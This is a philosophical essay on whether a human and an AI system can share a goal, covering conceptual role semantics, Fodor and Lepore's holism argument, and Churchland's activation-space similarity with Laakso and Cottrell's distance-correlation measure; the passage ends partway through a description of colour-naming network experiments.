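# Similarity of conceptual role as a test of whether humans and AI systems share goals

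## What it takes for two minds to have the same goal

AI developers and researchers often say they want machines to share human goals. One long-standing theory in the philosophy of mind makes it doubtful that a person and a machine can share a goal at all. On that theory, what a concept means for someone depends on how that person uses it in thinking. No two people use all their concepts in quite the same way, and an AI system may differ from any person more than people differ from each other. If the concepts differ, the goals that contain them seem to differ too. One reply is that goals only need to be similar, and that researchers can measure how similar they are by looking at the internal states of the person and the machine.

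A nurse and an AI system work on the same hospital ward, where the AI checks prescriptions and watches the monitors. The hospital says that both want to prevent harm to patients. Both stop a fatal dose and call for help when a patient falls. On most days, nobody could tell their goals apart. What would have to be true of the nurse and the AI for the hospital's description to be literally correct of both?

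Philosophers split a goal into an attitude and a content. The attitude is wanting, as opposed to believing or fearing, and the content is the state of affairs that would satisfy the goal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* makes this split because a person can hold one attitude towards many contents and many attitudes towards one content. For example, a nurse can believe that a patient will come to harm, fear it, or want it. The content is the same in each case, but nearly everything the nurse does next depends on the attitude.

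The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI systems. He argues that researchers who want to understand a system need to know its attitudes, not just which concepts are active in it. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active (capitals mark concepts, not words), the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents a war, it may believe that a war has begun or have war as its goal.

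Chalmers also sets out the standard view that attitudes are directed at propositions, which consist of concepts much as sentences consist of words. The content of the nurse's goal is that no patient comes to harm, and the concept HARM is part of that content. If the machine's concept HARM has a different content, so does its goal, even though the hospital uses the same sentence for both goals. Some philosophers instead take a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The problem remains on that view, because which worlds belong in the set still depends on what counts as harm.

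Whether a machine wants anything in the ordinary sense is open to dispute. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and argues that on this definition there is good reason to credit many AI systems with desires. It also notes the objection that a system's outputs may not reflect any stable state inside it. Chalmers prefers more neutral terms. He suggests that a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees, and that we can say this without settling whether thermostats have minds. The comparison between nurse and machine needs only this minimal sense of "goal". Wanting also has a role in producing action. In *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, Aydede (1998) discusses the generalization that someone who desires that P, and believes they can bring P about, will tend to do so, other things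 being equal.

### Conceptual role

So the nurse and the machine can share the goal only if they share HARM, or something close enough to it. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its content from its role within one mind, which is the pattern of inferences, associations and uses it has there. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes this as the concept's causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other concepts between sensory input and behaviour. He leaves out causes and effects that have no bearing on inference or decision. For example, if two people draw the same conclusion at different speeds, he doesn't count the difference in speed as a difference in meaning.

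The theory is most convincing for logical words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol, written \*. Someone who believes P and believes Q tends to believe P\*Q, and someone who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and to believe Q. It is reasonable to read \* as "and", and a defender of the theory will add that meaning "and" just is behaving this way.

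Concepts such as HARM are a harder test. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that the theory applies most naturally to logical terms, since these do not refer to things in the world. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill think that it extends much further, and their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, track them entirely online, or print them larger than a house, and they would still be stamps. Very roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept STAMP therefore depends on PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

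HARM seems more like STAMP than like "and". A broken hip and a fatal dose look little alike, but people recognise both as harm because of the inferences they draw to and from the concept. Suppose the nurse and the machine reason about patients as follows. The example is invented, and a real network of inferences would be far larger.

| What is known | What the nurse infers | What the machine infers |
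|---|---|---|
| The patient is in pain | The patient has probably come to harm | The patient has probably come to harm |
| A hospital error killed the patient | The patient came to harm | The patient came to harm |
| The patient has an injury | The patient has come to harm, unless they consented to it | The patient has come to harm |
| The patient consented to an operation | The incision is no harm | The incision is a harm that the patient has permitted |

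The two networks differ only over consent, and the difference hardly shows on the ward. Both the nurse and the machine let the operation go ahead, the nurse because there is no harm to prevent and the machine because the patient has permitted the harm. But suppose the hospital asks them how to minimize harm to patients. The machine then has a reason to cut back on voluntary surgery and the nurse doesn't, because a year of successful operations on willing patients satisfies the nurse's goal but falls well short of satisfying the machine's.

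The nurse and the machine might instead have the same concept of harm and disagree only about whether surgery falls under it, as two doctors might. Block says the crucial question for the theory is what counts as the same role. In his example, one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another doesn't. He asks whether they mean different things by "tiger" or only have different beliefs about tigers, and whether the answer would change if they differed over inferring ANIMAL. If every difference counts, the theory becomes a form of holism, on which the content of each concept depends on its relations to all the others in the same mind. It then conflicts with publicity, the requirement that different thinkers can have the same concept. Block offers no criterion of sameness. He guesses that a scientific account of meaning will replace the choice between "same" and "different" with degrees of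 similarity.

### Narrow content

In Block's version, conceptual roles run from the senses to the muscles and leave out the world beyond the body. This makes them a candidate for narrow content, meaning content that depends only on what is inside the individual. So an exact copy of the nurse, placed in any surroundings, would have thoughts with the same narrow content as the nurse's.

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Block imagines that he and his Twin Earth double are each standing by a swimming pool with their trousers on fire, and each thinks "water, thank God, puts out fires". Block's thought is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, yet both jump in, for what seems to be the same reason. Narrow content is whatever the two thoughts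 have in common that explains the jump. On other views, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains, content is determined by the causal links between a thinker and the natural and social world, so the two thoughts have different contents.

Block treats conceptual role and reference to the world as two factors in meaning. The second is hard to leave out for goals, because a goal's content is a state of affairs that would satisfy it, and what is in the head may not settle which state of affairs that is. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) raise this point against the version of narrow content that the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. A belief has to be the kind of thing that can be true, and they suspect that a state identified by its narrow content alone is not. The same worry applies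 to whether a desire can be satisfied. The nurse and the machine live in the same world, so nothing as strange as XYZ separates them, but their contact with it differs a good deal. The nurse has felt pain and dressed wounds, while the machine has had readings and text.

### Activation space

If content is a matter of role, we have to examine a machine's internal states to find out what it means by "harm". Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't tell which meanings a language model has from its architecture, training data and objective, because meaning lies in how its internal states relate to each other. They think language models probably capture important parts of human meaning, but acknowledge that the match is imperfect.

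An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. The network computes a unit's activation from the numbers reaching that unit, scaled by connection strengths, or weights, which training has adjusted.

Picture a network with only three units. Someone feeds it the word "harm" and the units take the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Written as a list, (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), these make up an activation vector. Three numbers also pick out a position in a room: 0.9 along one wall, 0.2 along the other and 0.4 up from the floor. So each state of the network is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and that space is the network's activation space. Say that "injury" puts the network at (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) and "picnic" at (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). Pythagoras's theorem then gives the distances:

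- from "harm" to "injury", √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14
- from "harm" to "picnic", √(0.8² + 0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.10

The network's state for "harm" is close to its state for "injury" and far from its state for "picnic". The activation space of a large language model may have thousands of dimensions, too many to picture, but distances in it are calculated the same way as in two or three dimensions.

Distances matter more than positions when comparing two systems. Suppose a second network is identical to the first except that its units are in a different order, so that "harm" gives (0.4, 0.9, 0.2). Unit by unit, the two networks' vectors for "harm" look unrelated, but the distances between vectors are the same in both networks. Neuroscientists also compare distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats the activity of a population of neurons as a point, and uses the set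 of distances among such points (the representational geometry) to compare animals, or a brain with a layer of an artificial network. If both systems receive the same inputs, a researcher can check how well their two lists of distances agree. One measure of that agreement, distance correlation, is central to the case for similar content.

A distance, however, contains much less information than a conceptual role. In the three-unit network, "harm" lies 0.14 from "injury", but that distance doesn't show whether, for the network, consent makes an injury harmless. A note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role semantics has traditionally also required sensitivity to inferences among concepts. Nearness in activation space may be good evidence of a shared role, but that needs an argument.

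### Having the same concepts and having the same aims

Two systems can have the same concepts without having the same goals. Even if the machine's HARM matched the nurse's in every inference, including those about consent, that would not show that the machine aims to prevent harm. A poisoner and a toxicologist may have exactly the same concept of a lethal dose but different aims. The reverse can also happen. The nurse and the machine may have different concepts of harm and still both aim to keep the patient in bed four from falling, a goal their disagreement over consent doesn't affect.

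Evidence about shared concepts and evidence about shared goals come from different places. Comparing activations while two systems process the word "harm" gives evidence about their concepts but much less about their goals, partly because, as Chalmers observes, a network would hold its active attitudes in its activations and its standing ones in its weights. A network could therefore have a standing goal of preventing harm that no activation shows. Piantadosi and Hill's argument is also mostly about concepts. They granted in 2022 that even models trained on both images and text lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use of words.

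Both questions apply to the nurse and the machine, and there is no agreed way yet to compare even the concepts of two such systems. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay on comparing brains with AI models, describes researchers as still searching for what it means for two neural systems to be alike and for a rigorous way to measure how alike they are. HARM will not have identical roles in the nurse and the machine, and probably not in any two nurses either. It is an open question whether anyone can measure similarity of role well enough to say that a human and an AI hold the same goal.

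## The case that role-based content cannot be shared

Block asked whether two people who draw different conclusions from TIGER still mean the same thing by "tiger". Jerry Fodor and his fellow philosopher Ernie Lepore turned that kind of question into an argument that, if content is a matter of role, no two people have a concept in common. The route to holism comes from their book *Holism* (1992), and Fodor's *Concepts* (1998) adds the demand for publicity. For any two minds, the argument goes like this:

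1. The content of a concept is its role in a thinker's inferences.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix a concept's content from those that merely express the thinker's beliefs.
3. So if any of a concept's inferences help to fix its content, all of them do.
4. No two minds draw all the same inferences.
5. So no two minds have a concept with the same content.

Fodor and Lepore thought it obvious that people share concepts, so they took the argument as a reason to reject the idea that content is role. Someone who is sure that content is role can use the same argument to conclude that nobody shares a concept with anyone else.

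### Meaning and belief

A truth is analytic if it holds just because of what its words mean, and synthetic if it also depends on how the world is. Defenders of conceptual roles would like to say that analytic inferences fix content and that the rest only reflect beliefs. The nurse and the machine could then disagree about any number of facts about injuries and surgery and still share the concept HARM, as long as they agreed on the few inferences that define it.

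The philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, explains the attack with the sentences "No unmarried man is married" and "No bachelor is married". Logic alone guarantees the first sentence, whatever "man" and "married" mean. It guarantees the second only if we can replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", which requires the two expressions to mean the same. Quine found no account of sameness of meaning that didn't rely on earlier judgements about which sentences are analytic, so using sameness of meaning to explain analyticity is circular.

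Almost everyone would call "bachelors are unmarried" true by definition, but HARM is a harder case. The nurse holds that an incision is no harm if the patient consented to it. This could be part of what the nurse means by "harm" or a belief about operations, and the nurse would talk and act the same way in either case. Some philosophers defend a line between meaning and belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* reports growing confidence in recent decades that a workable distinction is possible.

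Without such a line, Fodor and Lepore argue, a role theorist has no reason to stop anywhere between counting none of a concept's inferences and counting all of them. According to Block's (1993) *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, they rule out counting none because a great many words would then have the same empty meaning, so the theorist must count all of them. Block, who defends role theories, adds that the traditional analytic truths would not have helped much anyway. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. The pattern of inferences is the same for both, so it can't be what makes "cat" and "dog" differ in meaning.

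Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes Fodor and Lepore as writing that if Quine is right, as they suspect he is, then conceptual role semantics is false.

On the kind of holism that Fodor describes, even a small difference between two minds can prevent them from sharing a belief. Jones and colleagues give the example of two people who disagree about whether one man's opinion is evidence that Callas was a better singer than Tebaldi. On this view, they can't both believe that Callas was better. A difference in one concept also affects others, because each concept's role depends on its connections to them. In a passage that Jacob quotes, Fodor says that at the limit two minds must share all their states to share any.

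### Why Fodor insists on publicity

Fodor's *Concepts* lists five conditions that any theory of concepts has to meet. He calls them fallible but not negotiable. One is publicity, which requires that we not sort concepts into types so strictly that practically every concept ends up in a type of its own. He thinks it is obvious that Aristotle had the concept FOOD and that a four-year-old has the concept HOUSE, however little their beliefs about food and houses resemble his own.

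One of Fodor's reasons comes from psychology, which he thinks explains what people do through laws that mention what they believe and want. If everybody else's concept WATER is different from his, then "only I have ever wanted a drink of water" (quoted in Lalumera 2005, *Are Concepts Public?*), and the law that thirsty people seek water would cover one person. A law for the ward might be that staff who want to prevent harm, and who believe that a dose would harm the patient, withhold the dose. If no two members of staff share HARM, there is no such law. This argument depends on the assumption that a law needs exactly the same content in everyone it covers, which other philosophers dispute.

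Communication gives him another reason. Words express concepts, so if the machine's HARM differs from the nurse's, "the patient has come to harm" means one thing on the machine's screen and something else in the nurse's notes. Lalumera thinks this sets too high a standard for communication. Calling concepts "public" might mean that two people refer to the same thing and think of it in the same way, or in similar ways, or merely that they refer to the same thing. She argues that communication can start from sameness of reference alone. Two people can talk about the Eiffel Tower with quite different pictures and facts in mind, and talking makes their concepts more alike.

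Disagreement is more of a problem for the holist. Block describes two people, one of whom infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" while the other doesn't. If every inference counts towards meaning, "Rattling snakes are dangerous" means something different to each of them, so one isn't rejecting what the other accepts. Nobody could change their mind about a sentence either, since its meaning would change too. On the ward, either the nurse or the machine seems to be wrong about whether a surgeon's incision is a harm, and the hospital might want to find out which. But if holism is true, they mean different things and don't actually disagree. Misenheimer argues more generally in *The Publicity of Concepts* that we can't tell real disagreement from apparent disagreement unless people often share thoughts.

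Fodor also hated relativism, as Jacob records, and regarded holism as the best argument for it.

### Goals, between people and with machines

The nurse and the machine draw different inferences about consent, so if holism is true, they have different concepts of harm and therefore different goals. Holism also implies that they can't share the goal of keeping the patient in bed four from falling, which seemed like one they could share. FALL is connected to INJURY, INJURY to HARM and HARM to CONSENT, so their difference over consent affects the content of every goal that either of them has.

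The same argument applies to two nurses who have worked together for ten years but disagree about whether strapping a confused patient into bed harms the patient. It implies that they don't share the concept HARM and have never had a goal in common. Because this conclusion doesn't come in degrees, the two nurses fail to share a goal just as completely as the nurse and the machine do. The argument also implies that a nurse who changes opinion about bed straps after a training day loses the goals of the day before.

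The one exception is a pair of perfect duplicates, which Block sets aside because no two people are that alike. Copies of one AI system that run on the same weights are much closer to being duplicates, at least until they receive different inputs. So if goals had to match exactly, such copies could share them more easily than any two people could.

Fodor thinks this shows that one of the argument's premises must be false, and he rejects the premise that content is role. His reasoning is sensible, because most of us are surer that two nurses can want the same thing than we are of any theory of content. But perhaps we are sure of less than we think. We can see that the nurses work together, predict each other and correct each other's mistakes, and all of that could happen if their concepts only nearly matched. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, similarly grants that in principle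 holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

The argument cannot show that machines in particular can't share our goals. If a difference in role is enough to make the nurse's goal different from the machine's, it is enough to make any two people's goals different. If "the same goal" means something looser when we talk about colleagues, we should apply that looser standard to the machine too. The machine might fail to meet it even though a colleague does, but that depends on how different the machine's concepts are, which the argument cannot establish.

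### Block's two kinds of content

Fodor and Lepore also argue in *Holism* that conceptual roles are not compositional. Meanings are compositional because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and the way they combine, which helps explain how we understand phrases we have never come across before. But people infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake", and the meanings of "rattling" and "snake" don't settle whether rattling snakes are dangerous. So the role of the phrase can't come from the roles of its words.

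Block replies that conceptual roles can be compositional if we count every inference. The role of "snake" then already includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling". He calls this hyper-compositionality. Fodor and Lepore had considered the move in *Holism* and called it "perfectly mad", because it makes every inference analytic. Block says that this only asserts that holism is false. He adds that Fodor and Lepore can't use Quine against him here, since they accept that "brown" follows analytically from "brown cow". He seems to be right that compositionality gives holists no new reason to give up holism. He admits, though, that his proposal doesn't explain how people put new thoughts together. It also doesn't address disagreement.

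Block explains disagreement by dividing meaning into two factors. Narrow content is holistic and differs from person to person. People share wide content, which also depends on the world. If someone who thought that toads cause warts comes to deny it, the role of their concept TOAD changes, but the concept still refers to toads, so they now deny what they used to assert. We can sort bathtubs by size and shape or by price and durability, depending on what we want to know. Block thinks we can likewise sort thoughts by reference when we ask whether people agree, and by role when we explain what a person does.

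If goals work like this, the nurse and the machine have the same goal when the same states of affairs would satisfy each one's goal, however differently they reason. Whether they do depends on what their concepts of harm refer to, which is less clear than with water or toads. If "harm" refers to whatever the whole community's use of the word picks out, they share a goal and one of them is mistaken about surgery. If each concept instead refers to whatever its owner would apply it to, they have different goals.

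Fodor objected to two-factor theories in 1987 by asking what keeps the factors consistent with each other. In his example, as Jones and colleagues present it, Fodor's double on Twin Earth has thoughts with the same roles as Fodor's own. If a role is enough to fix a proposition, the double's thought is true if water is wet. But the double has only been in contact with XYZ, so the thought is also true if XYZ is wet, and it can't have both truth conditions. Jones and colleagues answer that a role needn't fix a whole proposition. It could fix a rule that gives one proposition on Earth and another on Twin Earth, which is how Fodor had described narrow content a chapter earlier. Block avoids the contradiction in much the same way, by holding that narrow contents have no truth conditions.

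The drawback is that reference alone then accounts for what two people's goals have in common, and role contributes nothing. Block also says that he isn't a "True Believer" in narrow content or in inferential roles, and that nobody has yet worked them out successfully.

### Brandom's norms

The philosopher Robert Brandom agrees that a theory like his leads to a kind of holism. Whiting points out in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that Brandom tries to explain communication without distinguishing analytic from synthetic truths. In Brandom's view, a concept is a norm that determines which inferences are correct. People can be bound by the same norm even when they draw different inferences, much as two chess players with different habits play by the same rules. If the hospital's practice settles what follows from "harm", then both the nurse and the machine are bound by that practice, and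 the machine is simply mistaken when it counts a willing patient's incision as harm.

Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, reply that appealing to norms brings back the old problem. If you think that DOG implies ANIMAL and someone else doesn't, you disagree about which inferences are permissible, which is a difference in norms. Brandom could say that this difference doesn't count, but then he has to say which norms do. They raise the same question about Brandom's claim that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. They ask what makes hers the very concept that he is struggling to grasp, and suggest that she simply knows more about tellurium.

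They have more trouble with his claim that mastering the concepts of thunder and lightning involves accepting that thunder will follow lightning. Thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, whatever our linguistic practices are. If grasping a concept meant mastering every good inference of this kind, they say, only God would have any concepts.

The objection about DOG and ANIMAL assumes that a person's norms are the ones they accept. Brandom could deny this. A chess player who is wrong about castling is still playing chess, and still breaks the rules by castling wrongly. But we then need to explain what settles the rule when the players disagree, and hospital staff may well disagree about what counts as harm.

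Brandom also thinks that having a concept involves giving reasons and being open to requests for them. A thermostat responds to temperature but has no concept of it. So whether the machine has the concept of harm, let alone the nurse's, would depend on whether its outputs really are reasons. Misenheimer also defends a social theory, and ties concepts closely to the words of public languages such as English. If using the English word "harm" were enough to have the concept, the nurse and the machine would easily share it. But the hospital would then learn very little from their sharing it, and wouldn't learn whether the machine will cut back on surgery.

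### Fodor's own theory

Fodor's alternative is atomism, the view that each concept gets its content separately, through a lawful connection to the thing it refers to, regardless of the thinker's other beliefs. The nurse and the machine could then have the same concept of harm and different beliefs about consent, provided harm has the right causal connection to an internal state of each. But Aydede argues that atomism fails Fodor's own publicity test.

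Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and wanted not to marry his mother, but Jocasta was his mother. If the content of a concept is only what it refers to, Oedipus both wanted and didn't want the same thing. Fodor says that Oedipus had two mental symbols for one woman, and that a concept consists of a reference together with a symbol. Two people who share a concept must therefore have the same type of symbol, so Fodor has to explain what makes symbols in different heads the same type. He can't say that they have the same meaning, because he introduced symbols to explain the difference between Oedipus's two concepts without appealing to meaning. He can't say that they are physically alike, because he rejects the idea that the same symbol must take the same physical form in every brain. The remaining option is that they have the same causal relations to other symbols, but Fodor had argued for years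 that no two people's concepts match in that respect.

Fodor could say that people only need to share the reference. He admitted to Aydede in correspondence that the theory then can't use content to explain behaviour that depends on which symbol a person has in mind. Aydede thinks this gives up too much. People in danger run to where they think Superman is, but they wouldn't if they thought that only Clark Kent was there, although the two are the same man. Everyone understands this, and can apply it to a whole crowd as easily as to one person. Fodor treats such cases as exceptions to the laws of psychology, much as he would treat irrational behaviour. Jacob objects that someone who doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother is only missing a fact, and isn't irrational.

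If Aydede is right, the strict version of publicity gives us no reason to prefer atomism to conceptual roles, because both fail it. That doesn't mean we should settle for shared reference, since an AI assistant that judged goals by reference alone would conclude that Oedipus wanted to marry his mother because he wanted to marry Jocasta.

### Whether every difference counts

Unlike these replies, Jones and colleagues dispute the step from "there is no principled line" to "every inference counts". They can't think of anyone who has explicitly held that a single difference is enough to change the content of a belief, and they call Fodor's holist a straw man. The holists they have in mind say only that two beliefs differ in content if they belong to substantially different sets of beliefs. *Holophobia* instead proposes counting only the inferences that a particular mind treats as if they were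 analytic, whether or not Quine was right. Not every inference would then count, but the nurse and the machine still might not share a concept, because the nurse may treat the rule about consent as part of the definition of harm and the machine may not.

Many role theorists have concluded that minds need only have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore reply that, as far as they know, this proposal has no details behind it. They also doubt that similar contents could replace identical ones in explanations of what people do. The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that distances between points in activation space supply the missing details.

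## The case for measured similarity in place of identity

Churchland's account of concepts begins with how training shapes a neural network's activation space. A trained network usually places inputs that call for the same response near each other, so the space splits into regions. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg described NETtalk, a network they had trained to pronounce English text. Its hidden units (the ones between input and output) had similar activation vectors for the hard "c" and the "k". On a larger scale, the vowels grouped together and so did the consonants.

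Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories that matter to how the system works, in activation spaces like this one. He contrasts this with the view that concepts are like words in an inner language. A Japanese study of his theory, *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, repeats one of his examples, in which someone sees a string sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a mouse's tail. For Churchland, this realisation is the activation of the person's mouse prototype, a particular activation vector, by the sight of the string. On his view, a whole activation space is a conceptual framework for some subject, such as faces or animals. Someone who thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth has a differently arranged space for heavenly bodies from someone who thinks that the Earth goes round the Sun.

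On this view, HARM is a region that fatal doses, falls and broken hips all activate, close to INJURY and some way from PICNIC. The theory is holistic because the content of HARM depends on where it lies relative to the other regions, so moving one region affects the content of the rest. But distances come in degrees, so a small difference between two minds makes only a small difference to their concepts. Churchland can therefore accept Fodor and Lepore's conclusion that no two minds have a concept with exactly the same content, and deny that it matters. Two people can be almost the same height even if no two people are exactly the same height, and he thinks similarity of content likewise doesn't depend on identity.

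He also thinks that this is how people come to understand one another. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, quotes him as saying that people react to the world alike because "their activation spaces are similarly partitioned". Their brains don't need to match connection by connection. The regions a network learns from labelled examples usually depend little on which examples it saw or in what order, so nurses who trained at different hospitals could well end up with much the same regions.

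McCauley finds a complication in Churchland's own text. The regions are a good guide to what someone will do in the short term, but how the regions will change depends on the weights. Two systems with virtually identical regions could therefore learn quite different things from the same new experience. Even if the nurse and the machine have closely matching regions for HARM this year, those regions might no longer match after a new training run for the machine or a training day for the nurse.

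### The same-space challenge

Fodor and Lepore named this theory state-space semantics and attacked it in *Holism*. They returned to the dispute in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), which explains the theory using Churchland's example of a space for faces. Each axis stands for a property that affects how alike faces look, such as the width of the nose. A realistic space would probably need at least twenty axes. If the axes are well chosen, faces that are close together in the space look alike to people.

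But if we replace the axis for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, the distances change and no longer predict which faces people find similar. So distances in a semantic space measure similarity only in the properties that its axes stand for.

In 1992 Fodor and Lepore argued against the idea of similar content. Churchland had proposed calling two concepts similar if they had similar positions in the same space. But two people's spaces are the same only if they have the same axes, and two axes are the same only if they stand for the same property. So to find out whether your concept is similar to mine, we would first have to find out whether your axes mean the same as mine, which Fodor and Lepore called "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

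Their later example is the concept NEBRASKA. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your semantic space has an axis for distance from Guadalajara and mine doesn't, and the theory gives no way to tell how much this affects the similarity of our concepts. We might also share the same axes but weight them differently. If you think it matters more that philosophers are well read than that engineers are, and I think the reverse, it's unclear how much our concepts of engineers and philosophers differ.

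The same could happen on the ward. The machine's space might have an axis for the hospital's legal liability that the nurse's space lacks. Both might have an axis for consent, but the nurse might give it far more weight. If similar content requires shared axes, we can't ask how similar their concepts of harm are until we settle these differences.

Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives an axis its meaning. If an axis gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, we need another space to locate those relations in, and so on without end. If it gets its meaning from a causal connection to something in the world, as with redness and red things, they saw no reason why DOG shouldn't get its content from dogs in the same way, and then we don't need positions in a space to explain that content. They suspected that Churchland didn't worry about this because he assumed that all the axes stood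 for sensory properties, an assumption they thought was wrong.

According to Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, by 1998 Churchland had given up the idea that the axes carry the meaning. In the passage Shea quotes, a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This is still partly a theory of conceptual role, but it also ties content to the world, much as Block's second factor does. Shea adds that Churchland's position stayed unclear, because Churchland still defended his earlier replies and sometimes wrote as if each neuron supplied an axis with a meaning.

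### Comparing distances instead of axes

A method for comparing networks that have no axes in common changed the debate. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, take Fodor and Lepore to claim that the content of each state depends on its relations to others, and that we could never find out whether two spaces contain the same relations or even similar ones. They accept the first claim and reject the second. If content is relative position, then two points in different spaces represent the same thing when they stand at the same distances from the other points in their own spaces. We can check that without knowing what the axes mean.

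Researchers could already draw tree diagrams showing which inputs a network grouped together, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had for NETtalk, and compare two trees by eye. Laakso and Cottrell wanted a number. Their method, distance correlation, has four steps:

1. Present the same m stimuli to both networks.
2. Record the activation vector that each stimulus produces in the hidden layer of each network.
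3. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of these vectors. This gives m(m−1)/2 distances per network.
4. Put the two lists of distances in the same order, so that each entry in one list is for the same pair of stimuli as the matching entry in the other, and calculate the correlation between the lists.

If a₁, a₂ and so on are the distances in one network, b₁, b₂ and so on are those in the other, and ā and b̄ are the two averages, the correlation is

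r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The score is 1 if the distances in one network increase exactly linearly with those in the other, around 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if pairs that are close in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

Many differences between networks leave this score unchanged. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in a space doesn't alter the distances between them. Doubling all the distances in one network has no effect either, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The networks can have different numbers of units, since the length of each list depends only on the number of stimuli. In the earlier example of two networks that differ only in the order of their units, the score would be exactly 1. But stretching a space along one axis does change the score. If one unit's activations vary ten times as much as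 the others', that unit will largely determine the distances.

Laakso and Cottrell's method also relies on labeling each point with the stimulus that produced it, so that we know in advance which point in one network goes with which point in the other. Churchland had described the basic problem as finding the right way to map one person's concepts onto another's, but distance correlation only measures how good a given mapping is.

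### A worked example

Suppose mind A has two units and mind B has three, and four words put them in the following states. The numbers are invented.

- Mind A: HARM (0, 0), PAIN (1, 0), DEATH (0, 2), PROFIT (4, 3)
- Mind B: HARM (0, 0, 0), PAIN (0, 2, 0), DEATH (0, 0, 3), PROFIT (6, 6, 7)

We can't compare the two vectors for PROFIT directly, because one has two numbers and the other has three. But each mind has a distance for each of the 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs of concepts. The last column shows what happens if we swap only the labels PAIN and PROFIT in mind B.

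| Pair | Mind A | Mind B | Mind B with PAIN and PROFIT exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM–PAIN | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| HARM–DEATH | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| HARM–PROFIT | 5.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 |
| PAIN–DEATH | 2.24 | 3.61 | 9.38 |
| PAIN–PROFIT | 4.24 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| DEATH–PROFIT | 4.12 | 9.38 | 3.61 |
| **Correlation with mind A** | | **0.99** | **−0.49** |

Mind A's distances average 3.10 and mind B's average 6.51. Putting the differences from these averages into the formula gives 31.35 / √(12.33 × 82.03), which is about 0.99. In both minds, HARM, PAIN and DEATH are close together and PROFIT is far from all three. Mind B's generally larger distances and extra unit don't affect the result.

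The exchange moves the labels in mind B but leaves the points where they were. The score drops to −0.49, because the state that the word "pain" now produces is far from HARM and DEATH. So the measure depends on which stimulus goes with which point, as well as on the shapes of the two clouds of points. A machine that reacted to the word "pain" as mind B reacts to "profit" would get a low score.

The example also shows that the measure can be crude. If we exchange PAIN and DEATH in mind B instead, the score falls only to 0.95. As long as PROFIT keeps its place, all five wrong ways of assigning the other three labels score between 0.88 and 0.96. PROFIT is far from the other concepts and accounts for most of the variation in the distances, so the score mainly reflects that both minds keep it apart from the rest. That is a poor test of whether the machine's concept of harm matches the nurse's,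 because the two disagree about cases that are close together, such as injuries with and without consent. To test the disagreement over surgery, a researcher would have to leave out PROFIT and choose stimuli such as "an incision the patient agreed to" and "an incision the patient refused".

Laakso and Cottrell used a different statistic in a longer paper of 2000. Shea explains that they ranked the pairs in each network from closest to most distant and compared the two rankings, with a score of 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a perfect mismatch. The six distances in the table have the same order in mind A and mind B, so the two minds would score exactly 1 on this test. Ranking removes the effect of PROFIT being so far away, but it also discards information, because it treats tiny and huge differences between distances the same.

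### Networks that learned to name colours

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on small networks that they trained to label colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They used all 627 samples of these colours from an existing database. A spectrophotometer had recorded the light from each sample at 61 points across the visible spectrum.

For the first experiment, they cut the 61 readings to 12 and encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the senses of different species.

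- The "real" encoding scaled each of the 12 readings to a number between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which gave the network 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
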